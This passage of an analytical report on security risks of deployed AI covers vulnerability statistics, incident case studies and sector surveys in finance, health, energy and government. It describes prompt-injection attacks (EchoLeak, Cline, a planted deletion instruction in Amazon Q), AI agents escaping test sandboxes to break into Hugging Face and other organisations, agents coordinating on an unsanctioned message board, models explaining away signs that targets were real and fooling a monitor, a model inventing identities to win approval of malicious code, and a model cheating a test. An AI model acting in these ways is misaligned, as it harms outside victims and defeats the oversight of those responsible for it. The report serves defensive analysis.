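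How quickly attackers act may matter more than how many flaws they know about. A firm that installs every fix two weeks after its release is safe from attackers who need a month to turn the published fix into a working attack. If AI cuts that month to two days, the firm is exposed for 12 days each time a serious flaw is disclosed, even if the number of flaws stays the same. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare old and new versions of a program and find what a fix changed. They attribute the rise in exploitation mainly to such attacks on high-risk flaws, rather than to large numbers of zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the maker knows of them.

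For AI software in particular, the evidence is a handful of cases. Kaspersky reports that in the second quarter, state-linked groups began exploiting new flaws as soon as they were published. It cites a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, as one of the first cases of such a group exploiting AI technology, but does not give a typical time in hours or days between publication and exploitation. Pillar Security found that attacks began within hours after a server appeared in a search engine, but this measures how quickly attackers find a target, not how quickly they learn to exploit a new flaw.

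A CVE's publication date can also be a poor starting point for measuring time to exploitation. Kaspersky describes a researcher who published details of several Windows flaws, most with working attack code, before they had CVE numbers. Attackers could exploit such a flaw before its CVE is published, which would make the measured time negative.

### The missing denominator

A count of vulnerabilities can show that AI software is becoming more dangerous only if it is compared with the number of systems in use. The most useful figure would be the number of successful break-ins through AI-related flaws per 1,000 deployed AI systems per year, with separate figures for systems that can reach money, private data or machinery. If that rate stayed the same while the number of systems tripled, each owner's risk would be unchanged, but there would be three times as many break-ins overall. The CVE catalogue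 can't supply this figure because it records flaws in products, but not how many people run those products or who has installed the fix.

A partial measure would be the number of exploited flaws per widely used AI product, compared with other software of similar age and popularity. This would account for both the growing number of AI products and the growing effort to find their flaws. Abdullahi (2026) similarly argues in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that security teams should prioritize repairs by exploitation, exposure and likely damage to the business, because severity scores alone are not enough.

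The natural denominator for flaws in AI-written code is the amount of code. *SWE-chat* (2026) found 0.47 scanner-flagged flaws per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits and 0.12 in those written only by people, although the study of public repositories by Mao and colleagues found nearly equal rates of high-risk alerts. Calculating a similar rate for the Radar would require the number of lines each tool had written in the projects the Radar scans. Without that number, a rise from six cases to 35 could mean that AI tools are writing worse code, writing more of it or signing it more often.

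## Incidents in working organisations

The vulnerability catalogue lists flaws but doesn't record who lost data or money through them. Incident reports provide some of that information, and one well-documented case is enough to show that a method of breaking into a deployed AI system works outside a laboratory. In six company cases from 2025 and 2026, ordinary security failures such as stolen credentials mattered at least as much as anything specific to AI.

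### Planted instructions in working products

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Aim Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, disclosed it in June 2025. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send out confidential material, without the employee clicking on anything. Copilot could read whatever the employee could, including mail, documents and chats.

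EchoLeak made possible the theft described earlier for an imaginary office assistant, but in a real product that large organisations use. The attack needed both a weakness peculiar to AI, Copilot's treatment of a stranger's text as an instruction, and a conventional one, a gap in Microsoft's limits on outgoing links. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers. EchoLeak shows that the attack worked, but there is no evidence that a criminal ever used it.

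In July 2025 an intruder used a badly restricted credential in Amazon's build process to add an instruction to the official extension of Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant, for a popular code editor. The instruction told the assistant to delete users' files and cloud resources, which it could have done with the users' own permissions. Amazon released the altered version to users, but said that a mistake in the intruder's code stopped it from running and that no customer lost anything. The intruder got in through an ordinary security failure and relied on AI only for the planned deletion.

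Planted text probably did lead to a break-in involving Cline, another coding assistant. Cline's developers used an AI agent to sort problem reports, which anyone could file. In February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan showed publicly that hostile text in a report could be used to steal the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. The developers switched the agent off but failed to cancel one of those credentials. Eight days later, someone used that credential to publish an altered version that also installed OpenClaw on users' machines. People downloaded it about 4,000 times in the eight hours before the developers withdrew it. The harm was small because OpenClaw is not malicious in itself, but someone with the same access could have installed much more harmful software.

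### Access tokens and a shared library

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It held access tokens (digital keys that work without a password) for these companies' databases at Salesforce so that it could record the conversations. In August 2025 attackers stole the tokens from Salesloft, the company that owns Drift, and spent about ten days copying data from the databases. Google's threat researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations may have been affected.

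The attackers then searched the copied data for more passwords and keys. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all. The attackers did not have to trick the chatbot's model, and the same theft could have happened with a conventional program. But the customers had given Drift tokens to use an AI product, and because they all relied on Drift, one break-in reached all of them.

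LiteLLM is a free library that lets a program use AI models from many providers through one interface. It often runs where a company stores the keys to its accounts with those providers. In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions, which collected passwords and cloud credentials from machines that installed them. The versions were available for a few hours at most. The recruitment company Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected, but that figure is not a count of confirmed thefts.

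LiteLLM's developers said they believed the attackers had got their publishing credentials through Trivy, a free security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its code. A few weeks before the attack on LiteLLM, an AI-powered bot called hackerbot-claw had attacked projects belonging to Microsoft, Datadog and Trivy's maker, Aqua Security. The bot stole access tokens and took over Trivy's public code repository, according to Resilient Cyber's *Week of March 2, 2026* (2026). Aqua did not fully replace its credentials afterwards, and attackers used the remaining access to spread malicious versions of Trivy.

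The failures at Aqua and LiteLLM were ordinary. AI powered the bot at the start of the chain, and it was the reason the victims at the other end had installed the library. The security company StepSecurity reported that the bot, hackerbot-claw, also tried to plant instructions for one project's AI code reviewer, a Claude model, and that the model refused to follow them.

A developer discovered the LiteLLM attack by luck when a bug in the malicious code crashed their computer. An MCP server in a code editor had installed LiteLLM automatically, so a company that listed only the AI software it had deliberately installed would have missed it.

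### The entry into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 the start-up Cathedral reported that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was taking part in a programme that pays researchers for finding flaws. The agents got in through business software that Anthropic had bought from other companies (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Headlines could give the mistaken impression that Anthropic's own AI had let them in.

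The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that they had accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held some business contacts and basic user account records. It said they had not reached users' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said Cathedral had first spent several days trying to break into its software directly and had failed. The 12-hour figure therefore reflects how quickly agents can find the weakest supplier and doesn't measure the strength of a company's own defences.

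The two companies disagree about how important the findings are. Cathedral called them a wake-up call for every American company, while Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and not disclosing all its activity. Cathedral sells AI security tools, and one of its founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic has an interest in making the breach look small.

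Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, gave a more independent opinion after reviewing Cathedral's draft for the Washington Post. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Post's story, reports that Stamos thought the researchers had found a serious problem that every company with connected outside applications faces, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. It also reports that Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic turned off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed repairs. Neither company has named the suppliers, so other customers cannot tell from the public accounts whether the same flaws exposed them.

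Criminals use agents in a similar way. Yildirim cites a Reuters report about a Chinese-speaking hacker whose agents targeted more than 1,200 business websites over several weeks and broke into more than 100.

The Drift and LiteLLM attacks had by far the most victims of the six cases, and neither depended on misleading a model. Cline is probably the only case in which planted instructions caused a real break-in. For companies adopting AI, the permissions they grant and the suppliers they rely on have so far been at least as dangerous as prompt injection.

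### The Hugging Face intrusion

Other incidents began in tests. AI companies measure their models' hacking ability with break-in exercises, which are supposed to take place in closed environments. In 2026, several models reached the internet during these exercises and broke into the systems of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

The largest known case is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it mainly to an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The model's agents were looking for the answers to a hacking test. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, copied some private data and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform. They also took over a customer's application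 at Modal, a cloud company, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

The agents in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident took 17,613 recorded actions over about four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds on average. They spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems. These figures come from Hugging Face's later report, as cited in Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

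The damage was modest for an intrusion of that size. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or software. Elastic, a security software company, reports that Hugging Face found the only customer content the agents accessed was solutions to hacking exercises in five datasets. Hugging Face still had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, and it brought in outside investigators. The same access would have given an intruder who wanted to harm the platform's users a good starting point.

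Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with the help of a language model that sorts security alerts, and cut off access on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, describes an attack run entirely by AI agents, but Hugging Face could not yet tell whose they were. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert only on 19 July, and the company linked its own models to the intrusion the next day, a week after Hugging Face had cut off access.

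During the investigation, Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial models to analyse the attack records, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack material. Other victims may face the same problem. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days.

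### How the agents influenced one another

OpenAI had set the agents separate tasks and they were not supposed to communicate, but they set up a shared message board. Wu and colleagues report that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations that investigated independently, counted roughly 1,200 participants on the board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. If all 700 used the board, nearly six in ten of its participants joined the attack.

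Some agents refused, a few objected that the activity was unethical, and some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Another agent hesitated because it had no permission to attack a real company, but continued after a second agent posted an approval that neither had the authority to give. This resembles Wu and colleagues' experiment, in which models carried out harmful actions more often when another agent had already started them than when asked directly.

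The intrusion is the closest real incident to the experiments on spread between agents, though the agents spread a plan rather than a self-copying instruction. It doesn't provide an estimate of R0, because many of the agents ran on the same model and were stuck on similar tasks, so some may have arrived at the same idea independently.

The agents persisted largely because of the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Most agents already had the answer they were supposed to find, but they wrongly believed that the grading software would also check how they had got it. They continued the attack for days without any effect on their scores. A company that gives an agent an impossible job and no acceptable way to stop could see similar behaviour on a smaller scale.

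### Cases at Anthropic, in India and elsewhere

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into real organisations in six of them, across three incidents. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in records the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records of many kinds and found nothing else as serious.

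| Model | What it reached | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company's credentials and several hundred rows of live data, some of which it may have altered when it deleted records | Recognised a real company and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A security company's credentials and database, through malicious software that 15 real systems installed | Kept describing the internet as simulated |
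| Internal research model | A company's web application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside organisations' systems | Broke in after failing to abandon the task |

The rate of six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, doesn't measure how likely an agent with internet access is to break into something, because many of the runs may have had no working connection and all were hacking exercises in which the model was told to break in. Because of a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests, Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access.

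In the three incidents from the first review, the models used basic techniques to exploit familiar flaws, such as weak passwords and services that required no login. A moderately skilled human intruder could have done the same.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that the real systems were part of the exercise. By September, after further tests, it had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers replayed parts of Mythos 5's run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it usually continued in reruns.

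If the models simply misunderstood their situation, accurate instructions and a closed network would be enough. If they tend to explain away warning signs, a company also needs controls that don't depend on the model's account of what it is doing. In a later test, one of Anthropic's monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

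Agents under test also reached live systems at Indian organisations. CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, issued a critical alert about the agents on 16 October 2026. Exposed credentials, public code and overly generous cloud permissions allowed them to access personal and confidential records, according to Kanchwala's *AI Agents Have Accessed Indian Firms’ Systems & Sensitive Data Without Permission*. *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that none of the affected organisations knew of the access until the AI providers disclosed it.

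The alert's full title, listed on *Cyber Suraksha*, a website of India's securities regulator, SEBI, refers both to agents under evaluation and to the misuse of open-source AI agents against Indian targets. A count of Indian cases should separate the two, because in the first an AI company lost control of a test and in the second a person attacked on purpose.

TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists three more incidents that became public in early August. Meta said its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into an outside company's systems during a security test. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had invented online identities to try to persuade a developer to approve malicious code. Researchers found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had cheated by leaving its test environment to look up answers, which is much less harmful than a break-in.

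### How far the test cases apply to ordinary products

Unlike in normal use, the models in these tests had instructions to hack something, and their developers had switched off many of the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked the surrounding infrastructure during the same kind of test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. OpenAI's monitoring of the models' reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face, but it was not running on those tests.

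Newer models also did better in Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The models may have recognised that the reconstruction was a simulation, and these rates are far too high to apply to an office assistant summarising email.

The incidents are more relevant to agents that have tools, a network connection and a difficult goal. Such an agent can do damage without any attacker if it assumes it may access everything it can reach. Opus 4.7 made roughly this mistake when it assumed a real company was part of its exercise because the company was reachable and had the right name. A business agent with access to customer records and a vague instruction could misjudge its limits in the same way without being asked to break in.

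Some of the models were experimental, but customers can use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including downloadable ones, to reach similar capabilities soon. An attacker could then deliberately do what OpenAI's agents did to pass a test, and would have no reason to keep the safeguards on.

### Official follow-up

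Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the case was likely to raise questions about liability and disclosure. Computer crime laws often depend on a person's intent, and no person chose the target in this case.

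Reuters reported in December 2026 that the European Commission planned to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had disclosed that agents left their test environments and broke into other systems.

The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that they never meant to test in the real world. The Commission could answer that the tests had real victims and that some of the models involved were commercial products. If the exemption applies, the Act would regulate a model's behaviour in a customer's office more strictly than its behaviour in the tests where the worst known incidents occurred.

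### Cases that never become public

A documented case proves that an attack route works under some real conditions. It doesn't show how often attackers use that route, because the public record includes only attacks that someone noticed and chose to disclose. After Anthropic's July disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two announcements in nine days did not establish an industry pattern, though they did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. Meta and the UK institute published their own cases within a week, but this may be more because organisations were suddenly willing to look for incidents than because incidents had suddenly increased.

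The test cases give a rare indication of how often victims fail to notice a break-in. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but neither the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July nor any of the Indian ones had done so. These victims learned of the break-ins because AI companies keep detailed records of their tests and decided to search them. Victims of criminals get no such notice. The sample is small and probably unrepresentative, since an agent that is not trying to steal or extort leaves fewer visible effects than a criminal who is.

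Those who report incidents also have reasons to be selective. Security companies gain customers from striking demonstrations such as EchoLeak and Cathedral's entry into Anthropic. A victim may lose customers by admitting a theft, and usually says as little as the law allows. Outsiders can seldom check a maker's claim that a flaw affected nobody, because the maker holds the records.

Public incident databases have the same gaps. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit group, relies largely on published reports that people submit, and the OECD's AI incident monitor gathers its cases from news articles. Their totals therefore rise with press interest, and they also depend on how an incident is defined. The Drift theft could count as zero AI incidents (no model misbehaved), one (there was one break-in) or more than 700 (each customer lost its own data).

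The number of publicly known incidents is not enough to work out how many occurred. If 1,000 firms a year lost data through their AI systems, one in ten noticed, and one in five of those made it public, there would be 20 public cases. There would also be 20 if only 100 firms lost data, all of them noticed, and one in five made it public.

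## Surveys and official assessments by economic sector

Surveys can cover organisations that never announce their breaches. They can also record what a firm's AI systems have permission to do, which internet scans and vulnerability records rarely show. But many survey questions collect opinions, such as how worried executives are, and these are not evidence that a breach has occurred.

Adoption figures also need careful interpretation, because a firm can count as a user whether one employee asks a chatbot for advice or an agent pays all its invoices. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment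 or productivity over the previous three years.

### What AI agents may do in UK finance

Finance has some of the most detailed figures. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 81% of surveyed financial firms worldwide are adopting AI. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, published a survey of 196 UK firms. It found that 86% used AI. The table shows how the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire described their AI agents, as reported in DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

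| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Take actions within fixed rules | 46% |
| Act, but need approval for certain steps | 22% |
| Start and complete actions with little human involvement | 2% |
| Communicate with customers automatically | 16% (34% including plans) |
| Execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers | At most 9%, including plans |

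Only about two of the 105 firms gave agents broad autonomy. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own, according to 凤凰网's *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times story.

The low figure is reassuring about agents making bad decisions unprompted, but less so about attackers, because the office assistant described at the start could leak a file without broad autonomy. The share of firms whose agents act within fixed rules, 46%, may therefore be a better measure of exposure, depending on what those rules allow. The most common agents in the survey were for office productivity and coding, which are useful largely because they can read a firm's documents or change its software.

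Of the 105 firms, 94% had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported testing for data leaks.

### A few common suppliers

UK financial firms increasingly get their most important AI systems from outside suppliers. Third parties supplied 39% of all AI systems in the survey, but 53% of those that firms classed as highly material. In 2024 the shares were 33% and 35%. The regulators warn that different firms answered each time, which may explain part of the change.

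The three largest providers accounted for 79% of cloud and computing relationships in 2026. In 2024 the top three had 73% of cloud relationships, 44% of AI model relationships and 33% of data relationships, according to CMS's *BoE/FCA*. Models looked much less concentrated than cloud services. However, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, notes in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) that some technology companies offer both the models and the infrastructure to run them. A bank that uses two companies' models as a precaution could still lose both at once if they run on the same cloud.

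The largest providers' share of relationships can also understate how many firms depend on them. Suppose 100 firms each use one of the three largest providers, and 27 of those firms also use a smaller one. The three largest would then have 100 of the 127 relationships, or 79%, even though every firm depends on one of them.

Shared software creates a similar dependence across different clouds. In July 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which helps isolated programs use graphics chips. The flaw could let a program break out of its isolation. *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* (Brackett, 2026) explains that it affected customers regardless of their cloud provider. A bank that had split its AI between two providers could therefore have had the same weakness in both.

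Only 24% of firms in the UK survey said they understood their third-party AI systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances, 凤凰网 reports. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a regulated firm may not know about a risk in the AI it buys: the supplier may keep the information confidential, the supplier may be unaware of the risk, or the risk may arise only when several suppliers' products work together. A questionnaire to each supplier could uncover the first kind of risk but would probably miss the other two.

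Regulators have begun to supervise the largest technology suppliers directly. In November 2025, the European Union named 19 technology companies as critical to its finance industry (Reuters, *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry*, 2025). Oversight of the UK's first four critical third parties, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, began on 13 July 2026 (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). The Treasury found that more than 65% of UK organisations rely on these four companies for their infrastructure (The Next Web, 2026).

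The UK regime covers only the systemic services that the four critical third parties sell to financial firms, and none of the four is mainly a developer of AI models. The regime may still do much to protect AI systems in banks, because a model stops working if the cloud service it runs on fails. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites a major cloud outage in October 2025 that affected numerous financial firms. That outage does not show how likely an attacker is to cause a similar failure.

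### Similar behaviour across firms

Regulators also worry that many firms' AI systems may react in the same way at the same time. In the simulated market described earlier, a single false report triggered this.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the whole financial system, examined this risk in November 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank warned that increasingly autonomous AI could amplify market swings and shortages of ready money. The assessment considered agents that respond to similar information and agents that interact across institutions. 凤凰网 describes a simulation from the Wharton business school in which trading programs that never communicated gradually came to manipulate prices by responding to one another's moves.

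How serious this is today depends mostly on how many agents trade, and the survey suggests that few do. In April 2026 the committee judged that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that posed systemic risk, though it expected the risk to grow, "potentially rapidly" (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, also says in this letter to Parliament that the Bank is working with foreign counterparts on simulations to learn when trading agents start to herd, and whether changing the goals that firms give them could prevent it.

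Outside such simulations, regulators have little data. The FSB surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on AI adoption, but they defined AI differently, and participation was usually voluntary for firms. Many asked firms about outside suppliers, but only a few looked for signs of correlated market movements.

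It is easy to record which supplier or model each firm uses, but similar behaviour shows only when firms face the same event. A regulator could give several banks' agents the same false report in a closed test and compare their actions, as was done in the simulated market.

### The call for stress tests

In a stress test, regulators ask firms to show whether they would survive a severe but plausible event. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee reported that neither the Bank of England nor the FCA ran such tests specifically for AI, and that the Treasury had not yet designated any major cloud or AI provider as critical (Regulation Tomorrow, *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The committee criticised the regulators' "wait and see" approach (Insurance Journal, 2026).

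The committee said that the Bank and the FCA must run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for AI-driven market shocks, but it set no date for them. It set a deadline of the end of 2026 for the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers and for the FCA to publish guidance on how existing rules apply to AI.

In the 1 April reply, Breeden rejected the criticism but agreed that stress tests were valuable, and said the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests. To help firms prepare, an industry group that the Bank co-chairs had already published two scenarios in which attackers use new AI technologies. In October the Bank was still considering a stress test of AI's effect on finance, according to the Claims Journal headline *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

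In November, the Bank committed to including a scenario involving frontier AI (the most capable models) in its 2027 test of cyber and operational resilience, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The test will examine how individual firms and the whole sector respond to disruption and restore their services. The Bank also scheduled an exercise for December 2026 on how the authorities would coordinate during several simultaneous AI-related incidents. An industry-wide simulation in October had already covered the loss of a global cloud provider.

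The 2027 test meets only part of the committee's demand. A bank could pass it by restoring its payment system within hours and still have trading agents that would join other firms' agents in a sell-off. For now, the Bank is studying that danger through its simulations.

The first designations of cloud providers came well before the deadline. In late November, the FCA also published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for firms that develop or use agents. It is narrower than the committee's request, which covered the use of AI generally and how well senior managers must understand it.

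### Health care

In a 2024 American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,200 physicians, 66% said they used AI in their work, up from 38% a year earlier. Few of those uses involve letting AI treat a patient, but even an assistant that only drafts notes may need access to medical records, which are valuable to thieves.

Medical images can also carry planted instructions. Jan Clusmann and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* in 2025 that they hid text in medical images and showed them to four models, including GPT-4o. All four were vulnerable, and the text could make them overlook a visible abnormality. The models date from 2024. A radiologist who also looked at the image might notice the error, but the risk is greater where a hospital uses AI to decide which images a specialist sees first.

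The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. It asked manufacturers to consider threats such as poisoned training data and inputs altered to mislead the model. The guidance may not apply to a general-purpose assistant that a hospital buys for paperwork, although text from outsiders can reach such an assistant more easily than a medical device.

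### Energy and industrial control

Energy companies used AI long before chatbots. *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites a 2024 US Department of Energy report that describes machine-learning models that analyse data from sensors, meters and power plants. Generative AI has since extended these uses to grid planning, permits, operations and security. The department's researchers warned that large general-purpose models can give varying outputs unless developers take precautions. Such variation is tolerable in a draft report but not in software that operates circuit breakers.

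These examples show where AI is in use, but not how many power companies let it control equipment. Control matters a great deal for security. If an AI system only reads a turbine's vibration data to predict when a part will fail, an attacker who takes over the system can produce a false prediction, but an engineer can check it against the turbine itself. If the system can also change the turbine's speed, the attacker may be able to damage the turbine before anyone checks.

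In December 2025 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and agencies in several other countries published joint principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to learn AI's particular risks, consider whether a task needs AI, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight with a safe way to fall back. They warn against leaving safety decisions to language models. They prefer designs that send data out of the control system to the AI over those that give the AI a permanent connection into the system.

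The protection from a one-way flow of data does not depend on the model's judgement, but an AI system that cannot send commands also cannot adjust the grid within seconds, which operators may want it to do. Still, planted instructions usually misled the robot-controlling agents described earlier, so operators should be slow to give up this protection.

### Government

ARI cites a 2024 Ernst & Young survey in which 64% of US federal employees and 51% of state and local employees said they used AI applications daily or several times a week. Federal agencies use AI to review drug applications, look for abnormalities in medical images, predict flight delays and analyse border crossing patterns. The armed forces use it for maintenance, logistics and targeting.

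In January 2026 the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He was referring to military competition, but a department that connects AI to its systems quickly also has less time to check what the AI can reach.

Government users may never learn of a flaw in the cloud service that runs their AI. Brackett reports that cloud providers do not fully disclose flaws they can fix without action by customers. In 2024 Microsoft and Google promised to issue CVE numbers for critical flaws of this kind, but the providers decide which flaws are critical. A flaw without a CVE number cannot appear in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, so the agency cannot use the catalogue to warn other departments that attackers are exploiting it.

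The agencies responsible for such warnings were under strain. In March 2026, according to Brackett, CISA had no confirmed director and had lost many staff. In early 2025, the government had dissolved the board that investigated major cyber incidents. There was no mechanism for checking whether a flaw found in one cloud platform was present in the others.

ARI wants the president to designate AI as its own critical infrastructure sector, with a lead agency, security standards and a system for sharing information about threats. It argues that a handful of developers build the models other sectors depend on, so no single company can defend against a flaw that spreads through all of them. A designation would bring companies and officials together, but it would not by itself limit what an AI office assistant can open or send. It would also add work for a shrinking federal cybersecurity workforce.

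### Size and probability of harm

To decide which dangers on an official list to deal with first, a regulator needs to know both the cost and the probability of each. Suppose one kind of failure costs £1 million and has a 10% chance of happening each year, while another costs £1 billion and has a one in 10,000 chance. The expected loss is £100,000 a year in both cases. Ranking them by cost alone would put the billion-pound failure first, and ranking them by probability alone would reverse the order. A regulator might reasonably worry more about the billion-pound failure, because it could bring down a bank.

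In December 2024 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined sixteen official assessments of AI risk in critical infrastructure sectors. None measured both the size of the possible harm and its probability.

More recent work in finance has not closed this gap. The FSB proposed indicators that authorities could collect, such as how critical an AI service is and how easily a firm could replace its supplier, but found it hard to match indicators to particular vulnerabilities. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) concludes that cyber and operational risks "have risen significantly" and that common technologies and providers are deepening the links between firms, but it does not quantify these changes.

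The 2027 stress test will assume that a damaging event has happened and examine the consequences, so it may show how much harm one scenario could do, but not how likely that scenario is. Evidence on likelihood has to come from the incomplete record of incidents and near misses.

### Fears and recorded breaches

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* surveyed about 800 business leaders and security officials in 92 countries. Of these, 87% identified AI vulnerabilities as a growing risk, a larger share than for any other cyber risk, and 77% thought online fraud had increased. Respondents rated each risk separately, so the 87% figure does not show how many considered AI vulnerabilities the greatest danger.

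UK financial firms had similar fears. In the October survey, 57% rated the current risk of criminals exploiting AI-related cyber threats on a large scale as high or severe, and 80% expected it to reach that level within one to three years, according to DIGIT. Business Quarter reports that work by the Bank and the FCA found that 88% of firms expected the hacking abilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years.

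The 88% figure covers attackers' use of AI, which would threaten even a bank that had installed no AI. The 57% figure may combine attacks that use AI with attacks on a firm's own AI systems. Neither figure shows how many firms fear a break-in through the AI assistants and agents they have deployed.

IBM's breach reports come closer to measuring what has happened. The 2025 edition of its *Cost of a Data Breach Report* studied 600 organisations that had suffered a breach. Of these, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and another 8% did not know whether they had had one. The 13% is a share of breached organisations only. If one in ten organisations had a breach in a given year, and 13% of them had one involving AI, about 1.3% of all organisations would have had an AI-related breach.

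Among the organisations with an AI-related breach, 97% lacked proper access controls for their AI. This figure alone cannot show how much such controls help, because judging that also requires knowing how many other organisations lacked them. People often quote the figure as evidence that the controls prevent breaches, which would be strong evidence if most other organisations had them but very weak if 97% of those also went without. Limiting access is still sensible for the reasons given earlier.

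Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which draws on case records rather than executives' opinions, analysed 12,195 confirmed breaches and found that the share involving a third party had doubled in a year, from 15% to 30%. Most of those breaches were unrelated to AI, but they show that attackers were already reaching organisations through suppliers while UK financial firms were outsourcing more of their most important AI systems.

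## Risk estimates and the dispute over how fast the risk is growing

Unlike a stress test, a quantified risk model is meant to estimate the probability of an attack as well as its cost. The most detailed models cover attackers who use AI as a tool, not attacks on deployed AI systems, but they show which numbers an estimate for deployed systems would need.

### How a quantified model works

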